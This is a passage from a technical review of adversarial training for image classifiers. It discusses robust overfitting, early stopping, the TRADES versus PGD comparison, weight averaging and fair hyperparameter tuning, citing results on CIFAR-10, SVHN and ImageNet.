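| AdamW | 65.18% | 39.64% | 69.22% | 38.63% | 0.20 |
| Muon | 78.04% | 43.86% | 85.74% | 43.68% | 0.02 |

With SGD, the two checkpoints score almost the same when clean and robust accuracy are weighted equally. With Muon, the last checkpoint is 7.7 points better on clean images and only 0.18 points (18 test images) worse under attack. Choosing by robust accuracy alone would give up 7.7 points of clean accuracy for a robustness gain that may be due to chance. A checkpoint between the two could score higher than either, and step 4 would find it. These are test accuracies, and the table has no measure of spread across seeds, so the thresholds only illustrate the rule.

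### How stopping distorted the comparison with TRADES

If researchers stop one method at its peak and train another to the end, the first can look better only because it stopped early. Rice and colleagues argue that this happened with TRADES. Its published schedule runs for 100 epochs and cuts the learning rate at epochs 75 and 90, but its released code stops after 76 epochs, one epoch after the first cut. When Rice and colleagues ran the full 100 epochs, the checkpoint right after the first cut was the most robust.

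They also trained both methods to the end of a longer schedule. These are the robust errors on CIFAR-10 under their own PGD attack, which was slightly stronger than the one in the TRADES code:

| Checkpoint | PGD training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 43.2% | 45.0% |
| End of training | 51.4% | 50.6% |

The best TRADES checkpoint beats the final checkpoint from PGD training by 6.4 points, but it trails the best PGD checkpoint by 1.8 points. From results like these, Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping alone could match virtually all the recent gains over PGD training.

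Gowal and colleagues later stopped both methods early and found that TRADES had higher robust accuracy, 51.91% against 50.80%. When they added 500,000 photographs to the training data, TRADES led by a similar margin, 59.45% to 58.41%.

The main difference between the two studies seems to be that Gowal and colleagues used stronger attacks in the final test than Rice and colleagues did. Under a weaker PGD-40 attack, Gowal and colleagues' two networks had almost the same accuracy, 53.87% for PGD training and 53.85% for TRADES. PGD-40 therefore overstated the robustness of the PGD-trained network by about one percentage point more than that of the TRADES network. The difference in attacks cannot explain why Rice and colleagues found PGD training ahead of TRADES rather than equal to it. Rice and colleagues also chose checkpoints on the test set, whereas Gowal and colleagues used separate validation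 images, and the two groups' training code differed. Gowal and colleagues averaged ten runs for PGD training but kept the better of two for other settings, which slightly favours TRADES.

TRADES also had lower clean accuracy than PGD training in Gowal and colleagues' experiment (82.74% against 84.85%), so its combined score is higher only if w is below about 0.34. Some of its lead in robust accuracy may come from trading clean accuracy for robustness. When Gowal and colleagues raised the training budget for PGD training from 8/255 to 9.6/255, its robust accuracy rose to 51.81%, almost level with TRADES, and its clean accuracy was 83.60%, still higher than TRADES.

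Newer results suggest that TRADES's lead is real on CIFAR-10 but doesn't extend to every dataset. In *Robust Alignment* (2026), Wang and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy for both methods and averaged three runs. On CIFAR-10, TRADES was 0.9 points ahead under AutoAttack with both a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-28-10. With the smaller network, it was 0.5 points behind on both CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. With the larger one, it was 0.4 points ahead on CIFAR-100 and level on Tiny-ImageNet.

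### Whether robust overfitting still happens

Work from 2025 and 2026 still finds robust overfitting when networks train only on the original images. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) reports that robust test accuracy under standard PGD training peaks partway through and then declines. In Yan and colleagues' SGD run, it fell by 4.1 points. The size of the fall depends on the perturbation budget. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compares budgets from 2/255 to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and finds less overfitting at 2/255 than at the larger ones.

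Changing the training objective doesn't necessarily prevent robust overfitting. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) studies a method that guards against shifts in the whole distribution of images instead of perturbing each image separately. The paper reports that this method generalises better than ordinary adversarial training but still has the same overfitting problem, and proposes a modification to reduce it.

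Lee and Chung trace the problem to training images that a given network cannot learn to classify robustly. They trained 60 networks of each architecture, using six training methods and ten seeds, and counted the images that all 60 got wrong at each network's most robust epoch. There were 5,217 such images for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for WideResNet-34-10. They argue that continued training forces the network to memorise noise in these images, which eventually overwhelms the useful features it has learned. They prove this for a two-layer network designed to be unable to represent some of the useful features, so the proof shows that the mechanism is possible, but not that it dominates in practice.

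The number of unlearnable images cannot be the whole explanation. Larger networks have fewer of them, but Rice and colleagues found a significant gap between the best and final checkpoints at every network width they tried. (The larger networks were still more robust overall.)

Lee and Chung also show that a badly chosen checkpoint can harm other networks. In distillation, one network (the student) learns to match the predictions of another (the teacher). The student overfitted less when the teacher was the most robust checkpoint of an earlier run, and more when it was the last checkpoint of that run.

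Standard remedies for overfitting help less than early stopping. Rice and colleagues tuned several of them on a PreActResNet-18 and measured the robust error at the end of training. Early stopping based on validation images gave a robust error of 46.9%. The closest remedies were cutout, which blanks out part of each image, at 48.8%, and mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, at 49.1%. Penalising large weights left the error at 53% or higher.

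A shorter schedule can sometimes replace early stopping. With FGSM training, 50 epochs of a learning rate that rises and then falls to zero ended at 53.2% robust error, about the same as the best checkpoint of a 200-epoch run (53.7%). But Rice and colleagues found that too few epochs left the network undertrained and too many brought back the overfitting, so the number of epochs has to be tuned. Each value requires a new run, whereas early stopping can compare all the epochs of a single run.

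### When extra images make stopping unnecessary

Early stopping matters much less when there is a lot more training data. Wang and colleagues, in their 2023 work, trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with TRADES for 400 epochs, adding different numbers of images from a diffusion model. They chose the best epoch by PGD-40 accuracy on validation images and tested with AutoAttack:

| Generated images | Best epoch | Robust accuracy at best epoch | Robust accuracy at last epoch |
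|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 171 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 274 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 365 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 394 | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 20 million | 399 | 64.27% | 64.16% |

The accuracy lost by using the last epoch shrinks from 9 points to nothing as the number of generated images grows, probably because the network trains on each image less often and has less chance to memorise it. In these experiments, an epoch always contains 50,000 images, however many are available. With no generated images, the network trains on each original 400 times. With 500,000 generated images making up 70% of each batch, it trains on each of them about 28 times. With 20 million, 400 epochs are too few to use every generated image once.

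Extra data also changes how long it makes sense to train. Without generated images, extending training from 400 to 800 epochs moved the best epoch only from 86 to 88 in this set of runs and lowered the best epoch's AutoAttack accuracy from 54.57% to 53.13%. With 20 million generated images, extending training from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised that accuracy from 63.69% to 67.31%. In six runs of different lengths with those images, the best and last epochs differed by at most 0.3 points, and the last was sometimes better.

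Wang and colleagues still kept early stopping as their default because it does no harm when there is enough data. Validation also helps catch a run that goes wrong. Results were less stable when Rice and colleagues added 500,000 real photographs labelled by an ordinary classifier. Robust error kept swinging up and down late in training, averaging 47.1% over the last five epochs with a standard deviation of 4.3 points, compared with 40.2% at the best checkpoint. They attribute the gap mainly to these swings rather than to overfitting. Since they selected that checkpoint using the test set, some of its advantage is probably luck.

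### Averaged weights

Many current recipes evaluate a running average of the weights instead of the latest weights. After each training step, the program updates the average θ̄ with the new weights θ:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \tau\,\bar\theta + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

The average mostly reflects the last 1/(1 − τ) steps. Gowal and colleagues found that averaging raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.41 points, about as much as switching from PGD training to TRADES. Averaging also kept robust accuracy near its peak for about 25 epochs, so choosing a slightly wrong epoch did less harm.

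Pan and Yao's benchmark suggests a larger benefit from averaging. PGD training scored 6 points higher under AutoAttack with averaging than without it. This comparison is hard to interpret because they say they applied averaging to every method, but they list PGD training both with and without it.

Weight averaging does not remove the need for early stopping. Wang and colleagues' 2023 recipe includes averaging, but without generated images their networks still lost 9 points by the end of training. Their τ of 0.995 covers about 200 steps, or roughly two epochs at their batch size of 512. This can smooth out short swings, but the average still follows the weights through a decline that lasts 300 epochs. Pan and Yao's τ of 0.9995 covers about 2,000 steps, or five epochs at a batch size of 128, which is still short compared with a long decline.

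Pan found that out-of-date batch-normalisation statistics can make averaged weights useless, so the statistics need to be updated before validation. Before step 3 of the stopping rule, the program should load the averaged weights, run a few thousand training images through the network without changing any weights, and save the new means and variances. This takes far less computation than a PGD-10 attack on 1,000 validation images. The copy saved in step 4 must include these statistics.

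Skipping this step could bias the choice of epoch even when the damage is too small to notice. Old statistics remain nearly correct late in training, when the learning rate is low and the weights barely change, but they can be far off earlier. Early checkpoints would then look worse than they are, and the rule would tend to pick a checkpoint that is too late.

Some training code already updates the statistics along with the average. To check, one can measure clean accuracy before and after recomputing them. If accuracy changes by more than a few tenths of a percentage point, the recomputation is necessary.

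### Reporting the best and the last checkpoint

Some papers, including Pan and Yao's and *Robust Alignment* by Wang and colleagues, report results only for the best checkpoint. Others also report the last one. The choice of checkpoint can change which method looks better. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, SGD's robust accuracy is about 2 points higher than Muon's at the best checkpoint (45.81% vs. 43.86%) but about 2 points lower at the last one (41.73% vs. 43.68%). On these results, SGD is the better choice for someone who cares only about robustness and has a good validation set for picking the best checkpoint. Muon is better for someone who plans to train for a fixed number of epochs and use the final weights.

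A single figure also may not show whether a new method raises peak robust accuracy or only reduces the later fall, which early stopping already addresses. A method that improves the last checkpoint by 5 points but not the best one adds no robustness for anyone who stops early, though it may make the exact stopping epoch matter less.

Another advantage of the last checkpoint is that nobody selected it for its score, so chance has not inflated its accuracy. The last epoch can still be unusually good or bad, and Rice and colleagues reduce that risk by averaging over the last five. Clean accuracy should be reported alongside both figures. With Muon, the last checkpoint is slightly less accurate on adversarial images but 7.7 points more accurate on clean ones.

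## Searching over hyperparameters

Early stopping finds the best epoch of one training run, but researchers still have to choose the run's hyperparameters. Many copy them from an earlier paper. Others try several values and compare the results on validation images, which takes more computation but can raise robust accuracy by several percentage points.

### How much ordinary settings matter

The 21 published methods that Pang and colleagues compared used three values of weight decay: 0.0001 in four methods, 0.0002 in nine and 0.0005 in eight. To see how much this matters, they trained two large networks on CIFAR-10 with PGD at 8/255 and changed only the weight decay:

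| Network | Weight decay | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | 0.0001 | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 0.0002 | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 0.0005 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 0.0001 | 86.21% | 49.74% | 47.58% |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 0.0002 | 86.73% | 51.39% | 49.03% |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 0.0005 | 86.97% | 57.57% | 53.26% |

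On WideResNet-34-10, accuracy under PGD-10 differs by more than 7 points between the best and worst weight decay values, but clean accuracy differs by only 0.27 points. Choosing by clean accuracy would select 0.0002 and lose 3.5 points under AutoAttack. Pang and colleagues' plots suggest that this is because a weight decay of 0.0005 puts the decision boundary further from the images, which matters much more for attacked images than for clean ones. Pang and colleagues don't report variation across seeds, but Gowal and colleagues' ten runs of one setting had a standard deviation of only 0.23 points, so chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

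Batch size has a similar effect if the learning rate stays fixed. These are the results for WideResNet-34-10, both with a learning rate of 0.1 throughout and with a rate that grows in proportion to the batch size:

| Batch size | Clean, rate 0.1 | Clean, scaled rate | PGD-10, rate 0.1 | PGD-10, scaled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 84.20% | 85.40% | 54.69% | 54.86% |
| 128 | 86.07% | 86.07% | 56.60% | 56.60% |
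| 256 | 86.21% | 85.89% | 52.90% | 56.09% |
| 512 | 86.29% | 86.47% | 50.17% | 55.49% |

At a fixed learning rate, increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 raises clean accuracy slightly and lowers PGD-10 accuracy by 6.4 points. Every run lasted 110 epochs, so a larger batch also meant fewer weight updates. Raising the learning rate to 0.4 recovers 5.3 of the 6.4 points, which suggests that the loss came mostly from a badly matched learning rate. Settings that interact like this need to be searched jointly, because varying only the batch size would have made large batches seem responsible for the whole loss.

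### How unequal tuning can pass for a better method

If a change in weight decay is worth several points, a researcher who tunes a new method and leaves its competitors alone can report an improvement that the method did not cause. Pang and colleagues also retrained TRADES with two values of weight decay. Combining those results with the ones for PGD training gives four possible comparisons on the same network, WideResNet-34-10:

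| | TRADES at 0.0002 | TRADES at 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training at 0.0002 | TRADES leads by 2.2 points | TRADES leads by 5.1 points |
| PGD training at 0.0005 | PGD training leads by 1.3 points | TRADES leads by 1.6 points |

TRADES is about 2 points ahead in AutoAttack accuracy when weight decay is equal, but when it is unequal, TRADES can be 5 points ahead or more than a point behind. The original TRADES code used a weight decay of 0.0002. Pang and colleagues found that raising it to 0.0005 was enough to put TRADES ahead of the best models the AutoAttack benchmark had reported until then.

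Their own comparison of optimisers has a weakness of this kind. On a ResNet-18, PGD-10 accuracy was 4.7 points lower with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, than with SGD. But they report Adam at only one learning rate, while the SGD settings came from a recipe that already worked well. Better settings for Adam might have narrowed the gap.

Unequal tuning is still easy to find in newer work. Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, proposed a method called AR-AT. It pulls the network's internal description of an attacked image towards its description of the clean image, with a weight γ. They set γ to 30 for a ResNet-18 and 100 for a WideResNet-34-10, but ran TRADES, MART and LBGAT with the default settings of their released code. (LBGAT trains a robust network with the help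 of an ordinary one.)

On the WideResNet with CIFAR-10, AR-AT led LBGAT by 0.9 points in the sum of clean and AutoAttack accuracy. Using γ = 100 instead of 30 raised PGD-20 accuracy by 2.6 points and clean accuracy by 0.4 points, so the lead might have disappeared if AR-AT had used the same γ for both networks. AR-AT also used a weight decay of 0.0005, while the TRADES default is 0.0002. In Pang and colleagues' experiments, the smaller weight decay lowered TRADES's AutoAttack accuracy by 2 to 3 points on this network. AR-AT led TRADES by 5.6 points in the summed accuracies, so it would probably still have led by a smaller margin if both had used the same weight decay.

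Waseda and colleagues list 50,000 training images and 10,000 validation images for CIFAR-10, but no separate test set. This suggests that they compared values of γ on the same images they used for their final results.

Brooks and colleagues tuned an existing method that widens the margin between images and the decision boundary, then reused its best settings for every variant they built on it. This avoided favouring their own additions, because any variant that outperforms the original method does so without tuning of its own. However, a good variant may perform worse only because it needs different settings.

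### Searching within a clean-accuracy budget

Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness*, treated tuning as a search for the most robust model that stays within a limit on lost clean accuracy. They tuned the share of images in each training batch that are replaced with adversarial versions, and the ε used to train on them. They measured robustness using a PGD attack with ε fixed at 0.3 for MNIST and 0.03 for SVHN, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

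Duesterwald and colleagues first tested ten values of the share and five of ε, training each of the 50 combinations ten times. Robust accuracy generally rose with both settings, then fell sharply when both were high. They attribute the fall to networks too small to fit such strong attacks. On SVHN, robust accuracy had several separate peaks and valleys across the settings, and the best region differed between the two datasets. They conclude that no single pair of values works everywhere.

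They set aside 12,000 validation images for the search and compared three strategies on a 30 × 30 grid of settings. Grid search tries evenly spaced settings, and random search picks them at random. The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) uses the results so far to predict which settings are promising and tries those next. TPE usually needed the fewest trials, although random search did better with very few trials. All three came close to their best results after about 50 trials, or 6% of the grid.

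The best settings after 50 trials came from grid search:

| Dataset | Limit on lost clean accuracy | Attacked share | ε in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 0.86 | 0.49 | 97.4% | 93.4% |
| MNIST | 1.6 points | 0.49 | 0.22 | 98.0% | 92.7% |
| SVHN | None | 0.48 | 0.049 | 70.9% | 40.0% |
| SVHN | 14 points | 0.22 | 0.032 | 85.6% | 38.3% |

On SVHN, the limit led the search to a different peak, with 1.7 points less robust accuracy and 14.7 points more clean accuracy. The MNIST model's accuracy on the test images was 1.8 points lower than with ordinary training (99.8%). This loss is slightly more than its limit allows, perhaps because the program applied the limit to the validation images.

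Their version of TPE searched for robustness alone and applied the limit only at the end, so it could spend many trials on settings that the limit would exclude. When the limit was very tight, TPE and random search sometimes found no model that met it. Applying the limit within the score, as Kira and colleagues later did, avoids some of the wasted trials.

Tuning these two settings did not produce a strong SVHN model. Rice and colleagues reached 61% robust accuracy and almost 90% clean accuracy at a slightly larger budget, using a different network and standard PGD training. The choices held fixed during a search, including network size, limit how good the resulting model can be.

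*Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) uses Ray Tune, which automates hyperparameter searches, to vary the settings of SGD. It compares the results on a Pareto frontier of clean and robust accuracy instead of fixing a limit in advance. Its attacks use less information about the classifier than PGD. They either reuse adversarial examples made against another model or send the classifier many inputs and observe its outputs. The settings that work best against these attacks may differ from those that work best against PGD.

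### Separate settings for two phases of training

Some training runs save computation by starting with clean images and adding attacks later. Both phases use a learning rate, momentum (how strongly earlier updates carry over into the next) and a batch size. In *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models*, Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2023) asked whether the adversarial phase should have its own values for these.

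The study tested three combinations of network and dataset: a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a ResNet-18 on SVHN and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The search covered nine settings. Six were the learning rate, momentum and batch size for each of the two training phases, and the other three were the PGD step size, the share of training spent on the adversarial phase and the share of attacked images in each batch. The study also varied the perturbation budget, the number of epochs and the number of PGD steps. Training all 19,208 configurations took about 50,000 GPU hours.

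Separate values make the search much larger. With shared values there are 320 combinations of the nine settings, and with separate ones there are 2,560. Mendes and colleagues measured the benefit as

$$\text{reduction}=\frac{E_{\text{shared}}-E_{\text{separate}}}{E_{\text{shared}}}\times 100\%$$

where E is the error to minimise. They used three criteria: clean error, adversarial error, and the mean of the two.

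| Criterion | Largest reduction | Average reduction between the best configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 80% | 9% |
| Adversarial error | 43% | 5% |
| Mean of the two | 56% | 6% |

The two columns come from different comparisons. For the largest reductions, Mendes and colleagues took any setting of the clean phase, however poor, and compared reusing it in the adversarial phase with choosing new values. An 80% reduction therefore mostly reflects how bad a shared setting can be. For the averages, they compared the best configuration with shared values to the best one with separate values, which is closer to what a careful search would gain. The largest reduction in that comparison was about 30%.

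These are also relative reductions. If the adversarial error is 50%, a 5% reduction lowers it to 47.5%, which raises robust accuracy by 2.5 points. Some of that gain may be due to chance. The larger search includes every configuration with shared values, so its best result can never be worse, and the best of eight times as many noisy results will usually look a little better even if separate values don't help.

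The direction of the effect is plausible. In the ten cases with the largest reductions, the better models used lower learning rates and smaller batches in the adversarial phase. That phase starts from a network that already classifies clean images well, so it may need only small changes to the weights.

### Cheap trials as a guide to expensive training

Training every candidate in full wastes most of the computation on settings that are clearly bad after a few epochs. Multi-fidelity searches reduce this waste by running short or simplified trials first. The simplest version, successive halving, works as follows:

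1. Draw many settings and train each for a few epochs.
2. Rank the resulting models by their validation score.
3. Keep the best fraction and discard the rest.
4. Train the remaining settings with a larger budget.
5. Repeat until a few settings have had full training, then choose among them.

Hyperband, a widely used method, runs several such tournaments. Some start with many short trials and others with fewer, longer ones, because nobody knows beforehand how well short trials predict the final result.

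Adversarial training offers a second way to make a trial cheap, which is to use fewer PGD steps. Suppose there are 27 settings, full training takes 36 epochs of PGD-10, and each round keeps the best third. The table counts k + 1 gradient passes per image for each epoch of PGD-k:

| Round | Settings | Epochs | Training attack | Gradient passes per training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 4 | PGD-5 | 648 |
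| 2 | 9 | 12 | PGD-5 | 648 |
| 3 | 3 | 36 | PGD-10 | 1,188 |

The total is 2,484 passes, compared with 10,692 for training all 27 settings in full. Using PGD-10 in every round would take 3,564, so most of the saving comes from the shorter trials and the rest from the weaker attack. The validation attack should stay the same within each round, whatever attack the trials use in training.

Cheap trials help only if they rank settings in roughly the same order as full training. Mendes and colleagues measured the correlation between the errors after training with PGD-20 and after training with fewer steps:

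| Network and dataset | PGD-5 and PGD-10 | FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Above 95% | Above 95% |
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | Above 80%, usually above 90% | Above 90% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | Above 80%, usually above 90% | About 70% at ε = 4/255, as low as 53% at 8/255 |

The low values for FGSM are mainly for adversarial error at large budgets, where single-step training can collapse. A setting can then do very badly in an FGSM trial but work well with PGD. On ImageNet, the median saving in training time compared with PGD-20 was 54% for FGSM, 42% for PGD-5 and 28% for PGD-10. PGD-5 therefore saves most of the time that FGSM does, with much less risk of a misleading result.

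Mendes and colleagues then extended taKG, an existing search method, to also choose the number of PGD steps for each trial. taKG fits a statistical model to all results so far instead of running trials in fixed rounds. The model predicts how well each setting would do with full training, and how much a trial with a given length and number of PGD steps would improve that prediction. taKG runs the trial expected to improve the prediction most for the compute it uses, then updates the model and repeats.

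They compared searches by looking up results in their table of trained configurations, so no new training was necessary, and repeated each search with 20 seeds. The goal was to minimise the mean of clean and adversarial error, which suits someone who expects attacks on half of all inputs. A speed-up of 2 means that the new search needed half the time to match the other search's final result:

| Compared with | ResNet-18, SVHN | ResNet-50, ImageNet |
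|---|---|---|
| taKG, varying only the epochs | 2.1 times | 1.28 times |
| HyperBand, varying only the epochs | 3.7 times | 1.97 times |
| Bayesian optimisation with full training only | 5.4 times | 2.45 times |

The first row shows the benefit of varying the PGD steps, because everything else is the same. On CIFAR-10, the new search took 22 hours instead of 32, which is about 1.5 times as fast and a saving of 31% (Mendes and colleagues report roughly 40%). Varying only the PGD steps worked less well than varying only the epochs.

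The largest speed-up came on SVHN, even though FGSM was least reliable there. PGD-5 and PGD-10 trials were still informative, and taKG can estimate from its results how reliable each kind of trial is. A tournament with fixed FGSM rounds can't adjust for unreliable trials and could discard the best setting in the first round.

These results come from short training runs of at most 16 epochs, and when the adversarial phase had 30% of the epochs, it lasted fewer than five. When the best configurations were compared, separate settings helped most with that short phase. Researchers now often train adversarially for 100 epochs or more, and robust overfitting, which can change the ranking of settings, usually appears late in training. The grid was also coarse, with two values each for learning rate, momentum, batch size and step size. The networks are older designs, and Mendes and colleagues did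 not test them with AutoAttack.

Their grid left out weight decay, for which short trials could be especially misleading. Pang and colleagues found that networks with a smaller weight decay learned faster at first but overfitted earlier. A four-epoch trial might therefore favour 0.0001 over 0.0005, even though the best checkpoint with 0.0001 was 7 points worse under PGD-10 than the best with 0.0005. One precaution is to keep at least one candidate for each weight decay value until the final round.

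Brooks and colleagues used short trials to tune DyART, a method whose distance measurements take a lot of computation. In the first phase, they trained each setting for 25 ordinary epochs and only 3 epochs with the DyART loss. The ten settings with the highest adversarial validation accuracy advanced to a second phase. From each sweep they kept two models, one with the highest clean validation accuracy and one with the highest accuracy under AutoAttack's PGD with cross-entropy loss. This is a simple way to show both ends of the trade-off, though a model between them might suit many users better.

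### Equal tuning or one fixed configuration

Two common ways to compare training methods fairly are to tune every method equally hard and to train them all with the same configuration.

Tuning every method equally shows how well each one works for someone willing to search for good settings, but equal tuning is hard to define. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, PGD training takes about 3.5 times as long as FGSM training, so giving both the same number of GPU hours would allow about 3.5 times as many trials for FGSM. Giving every method the same number of trials would instead favour methods with few settings of their own, because the trials would cover their range more thoroughly.

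Tuning every method equally also takes much more computation. Based on Pan and Yao's training times, training each of their 21 methods once on CIFAR-10 takes about 17 GPU hours in total. Trying 36 settings for each would take about 625 GPU hours, with only one seed and one dataset.

Pan and Yao chose a fixed configuration. They rewrote all the methods in one codebase and gave them the same network, optimiser, learning-rate schedule, batch size, weight decay and image augmentation. A separate file holds the settings specific to a particular method. This prevents anyone from giving a favoured method a better schedule, and other researchers can repeat the comparison exactly.

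They also apply label smoothing, which trains the network to be less certain of the correct label, to every method. They argue that it gives no method an advantage because all of them use it. Pang and colleagues' results suggest that this need not be true of shared settings. Raising the weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 on a WideResNet-34-10 improved AutoAttack accuracy by different amounts:

| Method | Epochs | Gain under AutoAttack |
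|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 110 | 3.5 points |
| TRADES | 110 | 2.9 points |
| FreeAT, which reuses gradients | 24 | 1.4 points |
| FastAT, a single-step method | 15 | 1.1 points |

Some changes to a network work only with their own hyperparameter settings. Pang and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.00005 with several activation functions (the simple nonlinear functions inside a network), because 0.0005 made those networks much worse. These functions would look bad in a benchmark that fixed weight decay at 0.0005. The method that works best in a fixed configuration may therefore not be the one that works best after tuning.

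Many researchers combine the two policies. In *Robust Alignment* (2026), Wang and colleagues use the weight decay, batch size and 110-epoch schedule from Pang and colleagues, but take each method's penalty weight from its original paper, such as 6 for TRADES. In one comparison, they train for 200 epochs instead to match competing methods. This approach saves compute and is transparent, although the original penalty weights may not suit the new schedule. Pang and colleagues recommend either tuning training settings carefully on validation sets or following a setup with a long record of use.

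Adjusting a hyperparameter automatically during training can also limit tuning. AR-AT has separate weights for the loss on attacked and clean images. After each epoch, Waseda and colleagues set the weight on attacked images to the clean training accuracy a and the weight on clean images to 1 − a, so attacked images count for more as clean accuracy improves. With the WideResNet on CIFAR-10, this gave 90.81% clean and 52.72% PGD-20 accuracy, compared with 91.71% and 50.35% for the most robust of five manual settings. With the ResNet-18, one manual setting was 0.6 points better on clean images and equally robust, so the rule saves effort but doesn't always find the best balance.

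Mehouachi and Jabari needed only a little tuning to test their new single-step method on a fixed benchmark. The method has one main setting, also called β, which controls how far the attack departs from changing every pixel value by the same amount. They kept all of Pan and Yao's shared settings, tried five values of β from 0.01 to 0.06 on the CIFAR-10 validation images, and found that 0.04 worked best.

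When they later added random noise and a further penalty to the method, they kept β = 0.04 because no other value improved PGD-50 accuracy on the validation images by a point or more. This rule discourages switching values over small differences, but the threshold is low. With 1,000 images, one point is only about one standard error of the difference in accuracy between two models that disagree on a tenth of them. If all five values were equally good and each was run once, there would still be more than a one-in-three chance that at least one of the four alternatives beat 0.04 by a point or more.

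They also trained a control with the same noise and penalty but an ordinary FGSM step. Their version averaged 49.62% under AutoAttack. The control collapsed on one of three seeds and averaged 49.34% on the other two. The new step therefore seems to help mainly by preventing collapse and adding about 3 points of clean accuracy. If they had compared their version only with plain FGSM training (37.28%), they would have credited the step with gains that came largely from the noise and the penalty.

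Settings chosen on one dataset may fail on another. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, a weight of 8/9 on robustness gave a good balance on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but SVHN benefited from a larger weight. Mehouachi and Jabari reused β = 0.04 on CIFAR-100, where the version without noise collapsed late in training, and they recommend a larger β for that dataset. The collapse did not affect the reported model because they had already used validation images to choose an earlier checkpoint. Trying five values on CIFAR-100 would take about three GPU hours at the speed of FGSM training in Pan and Yao's benchmark.
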